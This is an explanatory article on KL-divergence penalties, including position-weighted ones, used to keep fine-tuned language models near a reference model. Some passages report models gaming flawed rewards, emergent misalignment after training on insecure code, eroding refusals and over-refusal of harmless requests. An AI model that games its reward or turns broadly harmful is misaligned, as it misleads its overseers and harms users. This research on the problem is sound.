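# Position-weighted divergence constraints for keeping fine-tuned language models close to a reference model

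## Fine-tuning, reference models and measures of divergence

A position-weighted divergence constraint limits how far training can move a language model's predictions from those of an earlier version. The limit is stricter at some positions in a response than at others, whereas most training methods that limit this movement treat every position alike. The possible effects of varying the limit depend on how a language model generates text and how the distance between probabilities is measured.

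### How language models write and how developers train them

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the part of the response that already exists (the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens to a prompt x is therefore a product:

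π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, an action is the choice of the next token. Each token becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens, so the earlier a token appears, the more of the response it can affect.

Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a model that continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fine-tuning is further training that makes the model answer such questions.

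In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in them, given the preceding tokens. The model learns to imitate the examples and does not generate its own responses during this training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the best of several responses to a prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, whose scores predict those choices. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

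Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. For the question "What is the sum of all primes below 20?", the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF, but without training a separate reward model or sampling new responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change in each probability against a fixed reference model.

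Developers usually apply these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, a recipe with full public documentation, runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. "The reference model" can therefore refer to different models. It is usually the model produced by SFT, though Lambert notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve.

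### KL divergence and total variation

Two models that read the same prefix give two probability distributions over the next token. The usual measure of how far apart these lie is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

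Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "Sorry", "Sure" and "I", and a prompt asks for something harmful. The reference model nearly always opens with "Sorry". Fine-tuning has moved 0.30 of probability mass from "Sorry" to "Sure" in model A and to "I" in model B.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "I" | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
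| Total variation from reference | | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL(model ‖ reference), nats | | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| KL(reference ‖ model), nats | | 0.34 | 0.20 |

For model A, the sum is 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.80) + 0 + 0.31 · ln(0.31/0.01) = −0.235 + 1.065 = 0.83. The only positive term comes from "Sure", which had a probability of just 0.01 under the reference model. Total variation is the same for A and B because it measures only how much probability moved, while KL divergence also depends on where it went.

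The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them lowers model A's divergence from 0.83 to 0.34, because the distribution named first supplies the weights in the sum. "Sure" has a weight of 0.31 when the fine-tuned model comes first but only 0.01 when the reference does, and the main contribution then comes from the drop in "Sorry". Researchers call KL(model ‖ reference) the reverse KL, and most penalties in reinforcement learning use it. It is large when the fine-tuned model often writes what the reference would almost never write. The forward KL, which puts the reference first, is large when the fine-tuned model stops writing what the reference often wrote. If the reference gave "Sure" a probability of exactly zero, model A's reverse KL would be infinite, but its forward KL would still be finite.

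Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in either direction (Pinsker's inequality), so a small KL guarantees a small total variation. KL can be arbitrarily large even when total variation is small, because a modest shift of probability onto a sufficiently rare token can add any number of nats.

Both measures also apply to whole responses. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over responses (the sequence KL) equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along responses that the first model writes (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). Each token in that sum has a weight of one.

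### Why stay close to the reference

One reason to keep a fine-tuned model close to its reference model is to preserve abilities that the new training does not exercise. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the model lost much more of its older ability with SFT. Among the quantities they tried, the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured only on prompts from the new task, best predicted this forgetting. A quadratic function of that divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models, and for 96% in a toy setting where a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones.

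The toy setting also allowed something closer to a causal test. Shenfeld and colleagues found the perfectly accurate labelling of the digits that was closest in KL to the starting network, trained on it with plain SFT, and got less forgetting than with reinforcement learning. In that setting, then, the algorithm affected forgetting only through the KL distance. It is less certain how well this carries over to language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. In a linear fit, KL would account for about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. KL therefore seems to be a useful but imperfect predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forward KL, whereas the usual penalty restrains reverse KL, so their result supports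 staying close to the reference model in general more than it supports any particular penalty.

A second reason to keep the model close to the reference is that reward models make errors. A reward model is trained on a limited set of responses, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment without this constraint, in which the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text sounded. The model's continuations degenerated into strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier scored highly.

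Keeping a model close to the reference does not correct a bad reward, though. In the same work, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still kept the model's output close to natural language but favoured the worst-rated content. The labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing such text fluently in response to any prompt. When a program scores the output, the model has less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward. Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty for diverging from the starting model, partly for this reason and partly to let the model explore.

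The remaining reason to stay close to the reference model is to preserve safety behaviour. A chat model refuses dangerous requests because an earlier stage of training taught it to. A later dataset of customer-service dialogues, for example, contains no such requests, so nothing in the new objective rewards keeping the refusals, and they can erode unintentionally. A limit on divergence at least discourages changing them. The evidence on forgetting does not settle how well this works, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction-following and coding, but not refusals. Staying close to the reference also preserves its flaws. Some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and a developer who wants to train that habit away has to let the model diverge from the reference.

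### Two anchors

A method can use either of two models as the fixed reference for measuring divergence, and discussions of "the KL term" often don't distinguish between them.

A penalty toward the starting model limits how far the policy moves in total, because it compares the policy with the same frozen copy throughout training. A trust region limits how far the policy moves in one round of updates. It compares the policy with the rollout policy, the recent copy of the model that wrote the current batch of responses, because a batch is informative only about policies similar to the one that produced it. When the round ends, the updated model becomes the new rollout policy and writes the next batch.

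Many small rounds of training can therefore move a model far from its starting point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, stops rewarding a rise in a token's probability once it exceeds the rollout policy's figure by some margin, commonly 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 1% and each round raises it by that full margin, it reaches about 6% after ten rounds and 38% after twenty. No single round changes its log-probability by more than 0.18 nats, but the total change from the starting model is 3.6 nats. A penalty for diverging from the starting model would have opposed this drift more strongly as it grew, whereas the trust region is no more restrictive in round twenty than in round one.

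Brown and colleagues give a version of PPO's objective with two KL terms, each with its own coefficient, one to the previous iterate and one to the model from SFT. In practice either can be absent. Lambert points out that many developers take only one gradient step per batch. The policy has then not yet left the rollout policy, so the clipping never takes effect and only the penalty toward the starting model restrains it. Mistral removed that penalty when training its reasoning model Magistral, and loosened the clipping as well. Nothing explicit then bounds the total distance from the starting model, but the model may still stay close to it. The reinforcement learning runs of Shenfeld and colleagues also had no KL penalty, and they still ended nearer to the starting model than SFT did.

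The notation adds to the confusion, because Brown and colleagues write π_old for the previous iterate, while *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) uses nearly the same symbol for the pretrained model.

### From melodies to human preferences

The penalty for diverging from a fixed model comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, froze one copy, and trained another by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on rules from a composition textbook. The objective was the expected reward, divided by a constant, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy.

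Jaques and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original network as a prior because the rules used as a reward described good music only in part. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, and reinforcement learning with the prior brought that close to zero. Listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. Jaques and colleagues noted that one of the methods they built on had used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, and they used the pretrained network instead.

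Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to preference training three years later. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a reward learned from human comparisons. From each response's reward they subtracted a penalty, equal to a coefficient β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the new model and its probability under the original. The penalty kept the new model within the range where the reward model was reliable, and it preserved variety. It also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. When the reward was learned from 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

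Because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the original model, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a chosen total divergence. For continuations in a positive tone, they aimed for 10 nats over 24 tokens, an average of about 0.4 nats per token. The penalty constrains only the total, so a model that departs slightly from the original at all 24 tokens can incur the same penalty as one that does nearly all its diverging in the first few. The two models may behave differently, because the opening tokens affect everything that follows, and some tokens determine what a response says while others only finish a word. This raises the question of whether the limit should be the same at every token.

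## How the uniform KL penalty works and what it achieves

The usual way to keep a model close to its reference applies one coefficient, β, to the divergence of the whole response. Training searches for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the expectation is over responses sampled from the policy, and the last factor is the sequence KL. The coefficient β sets how much expected reward must rise to offset each additional nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, an additional nat improves the objective only if expected reward rises by more than 0.1.

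### The best policy under the penalty

For a policy that can take any form, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. As *Retaining by Doing* sets out, the objective J(π) equals β · ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Maximising J(π) therefore means bringing π as close as possible to π*.

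Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. β determines how much the other relative probabilities change. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time.

| β | Chance of a correct answer under π* | Sequence KL from the reference, nats |
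|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Lowering β further changes almost nothing. The divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, regardless of answer length, because the solution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. But a real network trained on limited samples may not find this solution, and can move much further from the reference model for the same reward.

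β is harder to choose when the reward model is learned, because a small β shifts probability toward the outputs the reward model rates highest, including any it overrates, while a large β limits how much the policy can learn.

Brown and colleagues give the same solution for each token. After a prefix s, the best policy gives token a the probability π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ). Q is the expected final reward if a comes next, minus β times the divergence over later tokens, and V is the normalising term. If every plausible next token leads to an equally good outcome, the Q values are equal and the best policy matches the reference exactly. It departs from the reference where the choice of token affects the outcome.

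A uniform β does not lead to uniform divergence, because the policy can diverge most where that earns the most reward. This weakens the simplest argument for position weights. But where the policy diverges depends only on what the reward measures. If the reward does not measure refusals, it does not discourage changes to the tokens that begin them.

### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

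An exact per-token KL requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models, at every position, and modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 tokens or more. An exact sequence KL would require a sum over every possible response. Training programs therefore usually estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. If w is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, the common estimators are

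k1 = −ln w, k2 = ½ (ln w)², k3 = w − 1 − ln w

Model A from the earlier three-word example, which had moved 0.30 of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", shows how they behave.

| Sampled token | Chance of sampling it | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 1.60 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "I" | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.31 | 0.03 | 3.43 | 5.90 | 2.47 |
| Average | | | 0.83 | 1.88 | 0.83 |

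On average, k1 and k3 both give the true divergence of 0.83 nats, while k2 is too high here. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. When a program differentiates an estimate, it treats the sampled token as fixed and ignores that changing the probabilities also changes which tokens the policy samples. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the average gradient of each estimator when it is added directly to the training loss. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. k2 gives the wrong value for the per-token reverse KL but the correct gradient. k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL instead.

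This last result applies to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for reasoning training. GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt against their average and adds k3 to the loss. This penalty has the value of a reverse KL, but it pulls the policy toward the reference as a forward KL would.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as the early RLHF systems did. The program then treats the estimate as a constant when computing gradients, and reinforcement learning makes responses with a high penalty less likely. Used this way, k1 gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence KL, but k3 does not.

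Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable at several settings, and k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences for Llama. Two papers that report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may therefore describe models trained under quite different constraints.

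### Why one coefficient does not weight tokens equally

The sequence KL and the sum of per-token KLs have the same value, but a per-token loss does not have the same gradient as the sequence KL. Let ρ_t be the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) of the token sampled at position t, and g_t the gradient of that token's log-probability. The gradient of the sequence KL is the expected product of two sums, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_T) · (g₁ + … + g_T). Zhang and Ba split this product by position. Where the log-ratio belongs to an earlier token than the gradient, the prefix already determines the log-ratio, while g_t averages to zero over the possible next tokens. Those products vanish, which leaves

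sequence KL: E[ Σ_t (ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T) · g_t ]

per-token loss: E[ Σ_t ρ_t · g_t ]

The sequence version multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. The per-token version uses only the token's own log-ratio, because it treats the prefixes as fixed and so leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

For a response of four tokens with log-ratios 0, 0, 0.5 and 2, the sequence KL multiplies the tokens' gradients by 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, while the per-token loss multiplies them by 0, 0, 0.5 and 2. The sequence KL discourages the first token even though the policy and the reference assign it the same probability, because in this sample it was followed by tokens on which they disagree.

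Because g_t averages to zero, any amount that is the same for every possible token at a position cancels out on average, so the sequence KL does not penalise early tokens merely because more text follows them. Only the difference between a token and its alternatives remains. For example, the sequence KL discourages an opening "Sure" if the text after "Sure" diverges from the reference more than the text after "Sorry" would. In this sense, a uniform sequence penalty already accounts for the influence of early tokens, at least as far as that influence shows up as later divergence.

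This adds noise, since the factor for the first token of a long response sums thousands of log-ratios from a single sample. Zhang and Ba recommend the per-token loss for reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. GRPO with its usual per-token penalty reached 31.2%. With a reference model that slowly follows the policy (an exponential moving average of the policy's weights), it reached 34.8%. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving reference with the sequence KL, reached 10.6%.

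This seems to conflict with the result of Shah and colleagues, who got better models by putting k1 in the reward, the sequence-level version of the penalty. But they capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so the sums had fairly few terms, and their per-token alternative was k3, which has a forward-KL gradient. WARP is also a separate algorithm, so its deficit may not be due entirely to the choice of KL. Neither experiment changes only the treatment of later tokens.

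The quality of the KL estimate also affects accuracy. When Zhang and Ba replaced the single sampled token with an exact sum over the 32 most likely tokens and an estimate for the rest, average accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3% with the forward KL and to 36.4% with the reverse KL. The reverse KL matched the forward KL once they added a term that moved probability away from the most likely tokens.

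Averaging the penalty over length can also give tokens unequal weights. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. If the program averages within each response and then across the two, each token in the short response has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/2,000. If it averages over all tokens in the batch, every token has a weight of 1/1,100. Zhang and Ba used the first scheme for mathematics and the second for search.

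Averaging within responses also produces a mild position weighting. Both responses have a first token, with a combined weight of 0.0055, but only the long one has a 500th token, with a weight of 0.0005. The first position therefore has eleven times the weight of the 500th. Part of that gap exists because fewer responses reach position 500, but under the batch average the first position would have only twice the weight. Zhang and Ba average the reward term in the same way, so the averaging changes how much each token counts relative to others but preserves the balance between reward and penalty at any single token.

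Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that the penalty also falls unevenly on different kinds of text. They divide a reasoning response into long passages that work out an answer and brief decisions about whether to accept it or try again. A passage of L tokens adds L log-ratios to the penalty, while a decision, which they model as a single action, adds one. If tokens diverge by similar amounts, the immediate penalty on a passage is about L times as large as the penalty on a decision, and L is often in the hundreds. The reward reinforces both with the same strength. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits changes in how a model works out answers much more than changes in its decisions, which it barely limits, and that this partly explains why reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

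The count is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion by itself. The penalty per token is the same in both places, and a passage accumulates more of it because it is longer. Under the sequence KL, a decision to try again also adds the divergence of the next attempt, and the recursive equations of Zhao and colleagues include it.

Their experiment does not isolate the penalty either. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on other sizes. On three-digit by nine-digit products, the model trained with reinforcement learning was right 34% of the time, and the model trained with SFT on examples with self-correction was right 0% of the time. On hard problems, the reinforcement learning model still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, while the SFT model rejected almost none. This is good evidence that the two methods teach different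 decisions, but testing the explanation would require comparing reinforcement learning with and without the penalty.

### Over-optimisation of the reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement of what the penalty does against a flawed reward. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labelled pairs they trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored its responses with the gold model.

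The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the sequence KL from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline began later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, so methods without a separate reward model can also over-optimise.

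Most of these runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its size, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have done. At equal distance, the small reward model gave the penalised policy a higher score, but the gold model did not. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings, and PPO's clipping was also limiting each update. If a weighted penalty also reduced the distance without improving the gold score at a given distance, it would have little advantage over a well-chosen stopping point.

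Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 responses adds only 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar improvement. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. A uniform limit on total KL does not distinguish between changes that add divergence without affecting the reward and small, well-aimed changes that can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

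### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues showed that KL divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting fairly well, but this doesn't establish that a KL penalty reduces forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the penalty seems to help little. *Retaining by Doing* compares GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0) on Llama and Qwen models, with instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic as target tasks. The trade-off between gains on the target task and losses elsewhere was about the same in both cases, except for the Llama models trained on instruction-following. The measure of losses included two sets of safety prompts.

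The likely reason is that reinforcement learning already keeps the policy close to the starting model. The policy learns from its own responses, so training mostly reweights responses that the starting model might have written. In a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that such training converges to the solution nearest to the starting model in KL, even without a penalty. This agrees with the 10% example above, where the solution for a very small β is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

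SFT has no such tendency, because its examples can come from any source. *Retaining by Doing* also reports that SFT forgets much less when the model writes new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. Training on the model's own text may therefore prevent some of the forgetting that developers would otherwise use a penalty to prevent.

### Emergent misalignment

A uniform penalty helps most clearly in SFT on harmful data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful examples from four domains, with 5,400 examples per domain. In some runs they added a KL penalty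 toward the original model, computed on the same training examples, with a coefficient of 0.1. A second language model judged the answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

| Training data | Harmful answers to general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Harmful answers in the training domain, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
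| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment in every domain, although it was never applied to general questions. It also suppressed between a third and three fifths of the behaviour the data was meant to teach. This suppression is welcome when the data is harmful, but it suggests the penalty would also impede legitimate training that requires a large change.

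Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three levels with swapped operators, ordinary SFT scored between 30% and 38%, while SFT with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, no better than the model before training. On ordinary algebra, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it. On questions in Faroese, which the original model handled badly, it scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. How much the penalty hinders learning therefore depends on the task, and it does not always hinder the learning of unfamiliar material. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

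Mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction data, selected because misaligned models assigned it especially low probability, achieved the benefit with fewer drawbacks. It cut general misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned the swapped operators. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the misalignment became general again after a little further training without the KL penalty. The penalty may thus keep the model close to the reference during training without making it more robust afterwards.

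### Reasoning training without the penalty

Some RLVR recipes, including the one for Mistral's Magistral, drop the penalty for diverging from the starting model because a checking program is harder to exploit than a reward model and developers want the policy to explore. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, since training no longer requires storing a reference model.

There is some evidence that the penalty lowers accuracy in this setting. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the models in both stable configurations scored lower on mathematics as β rose. Kaczér and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO on school mathematics, and accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1. They tested on only 100 problems with three random seeds, so the three-point difference could be noise.

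The main reason to keep a small penalty is stability. Zhang and Ba found that training all of a model's weights could collapse without one, and they used β = 0.001. Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, which speeds up large runs by letting the copy of the model that writes the responses lag several updates behind the copy being trained. These runs became unstable without a penalty, and β = 0.005 was enough to stabilize them, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Here the penalty seems to act partly as a trust region, even though it is measured against the starting model.

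It is less clear how much safety a reasoning recipe loses when it drops the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues measured emergent misalignment only after SFT, and their reinforcement learning test covered only mathematics. *Retaining by Doing* reports similar losses with and without a penalty, which is mildly reassuring, but it averages safety prompts together with other abilities, and its training tasks were harmless.

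## What changes when the penalty depends on position

A position-weighted penalty splits the sequence KL into one term per token and gives each term its own coefficient. The unweighted terms add up exactly to the sequence KL, but with unequal coefficients the sum is generally no longer a divergence between two distributions over responses. This changes what the penalty guarantees and which policy is best under it.

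### The chain rule

A model's probability for a response is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio between two models is a sum:

ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T

The sequence KL is the average of the left side over responses that the trained model writes. On the right side, fix a prefix and average ρ_t over the trained model's possible next tokens. The result is, by definition, the per-token KL after that prefix. Averaging again over prefixes gives the chain rule:

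KL(π ‖ π_ref) = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T

D_t is the expected per-token KL at position t. Responses vary in length, but we can treat a finished response as continuing with end tokens that both models predict with certainty, so the extra positions add zero KL. Tang and Munos (2025) instead write the rule with a random length in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

The prefixes must come from the trained model. Suppose the reference nearly always opens with "Sorry" and the trained model always opens with "Sure". If the prefixes came from the reference, D₂ would mostly measure how much the models disagree after "Sorry", an opening the trained model never writes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents constrained SFT, which takes its prefixes from the fine-tuning examples, so its penalty is not exactly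 a weighted sequence KL.

By the chain rule, the sum K_m = D₁ + … + D_m is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the first m tokens. K_m never decreases as m grows, and K_T is the sequence KL.

### Weighted sums as penalties on prefixes

Now give each term a weight w_t. Since D_t = K_t − K_{t−1}, with K₀ = 0, the weighted sum is

w₁K₁ + w₂(K₂ − K₁) + … + w_T(K_T − K_{T−1})

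Each K_m appears once with the factor w_m and once with the factor −w_{m+1}. Collecting terms (summation by parts) gives

Σ_t w_t D_t = Σ_m (w_m − w_{m+1}) · K_m, with w_{T+1} = 0

If all weights equal one, every difference is zero except the last, and only the sequence KL remains. If the weights never increase, no coefficient is negative, and the penalty is a sum of prefix penalties, one for each prefix that ends where the weights drop. Each of these also covers every shorter prefix, because K_m includes their divergence.

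*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of DPO whose weights shrink by a constant factor γ at each token. If γ = 0.98 and the first weight is one, the corresponding KL penalty equals the expected divergence of a response that has a 2% chance of stopping after each token. For long responses, the average stopping point is token 50.

Increasing weights can't be read this way. With weights of 1 and 2 on a two-token response, the penalty is 2K₂ − K₁. This penalty is never negative, but moving a nat of divergence from the second token to the first halves the penalty on that nat. Increasing weights put the extra penalty on how the policy continues its own prefixes, even those the reference model would almost never generate.

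The weights in constrained SFT rise and then fall. Qi and colleagues use 0.5 at the first token, 2 at the second to fifth, and 0.1 afterwards. In the KL penalty from which they derive their method, with prefixes from the trained model, these weights would make the penalty −1.5K₁ + 1.9K₅ + 0.1K_T, where K_t is the KL divergence over the first t tokens. This would penalize a nat of divergence at the first token a quarter as much as a nat at the second.

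A developer can also limit prefix divergences directly. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the constraint that, for every t, the divergence over the first t tokens may not exceed t · δ. It measures this divergence from the rollout policy, which comes first in the KL, so the method is a trust region. Limiting K_m in the same way is closely related to using non-increasing weights. If the policy can take any form, the best policy under such limits also maximises the reward minus a penalty with a non-negative multiplier on each K_m. The weight at position t is the sum of the multipliers for lengths t and above, so it can only stay the same or fall as t grows.

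Weights also affect how much later text counts against an early token. The gradient of the weighted sum multiplies token t's gradient by w_tρ_t + w_{t+1}ρ_{t+1} + … + w_Tρ_T. For the four-token response with log-ratios 0, 0, 0.5 and 2, uniform weights gave multipliers of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The first token's weight is still 1, but the penalty now does much less to discourage an opening that leads to divergent text. By contrast, the weights in a per-token loss only rescale each token's own term.

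### The best policy when β depends on position

Let β_t = β · w_t be the coefficient at position t. The objective is then the expected reward minus the sum of β_t · D_t. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) study this objective in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, for models that generate images by removing noise in a fixed number of steps. They use a separate coefficient for each step so that they can make each one large enough for the problem to have a unique, well-behaved solution.

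The best policy follows by working backwards from the last token. Let V_t(s) be the highest achievable expected reward, minus the remaining penalties, when the model is about to choose token t after prefix s. Once the response is complete, no penalties remain, and V_{T+1} is the reward r(x, y). At any earlier position, the policy must choose a distribution over next tokens a that maximises

E[ V_{t+1}(s, a) ] − β_t · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

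This is the uniform problem for a single choice, with V_{t+1} in place of the reward, so the solution has the familiar exponential form:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (V_{t+1}(s, a) − V_t(s)) / β_t )

V_t(s) = β_t · ln E_ref[ exp( V_{t+1}(s, a) / β_t ) ]

When β_t is very large, the policy copies the reference at that position, and V_t is the average value of the reference's next tokens. As β_t approaches zero, V_t approaches the value of the best next token. For a constant β, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the gap between V_t and the best value without a penalty is at most β times the number of remaining tokens times ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability that the reference gives to any available token.

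A constant β also simplifies the recursion to exp(V_t/β) = E_ref[exp(V_{t+1}/β)], and repeated substitution combines the nested expectations into one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the resulting formula for language models, in which V_t(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The intermediate values cancel in the product of the token probabilities, leaving π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − V₁)/β), the whole-response formula for a uniform penalty.

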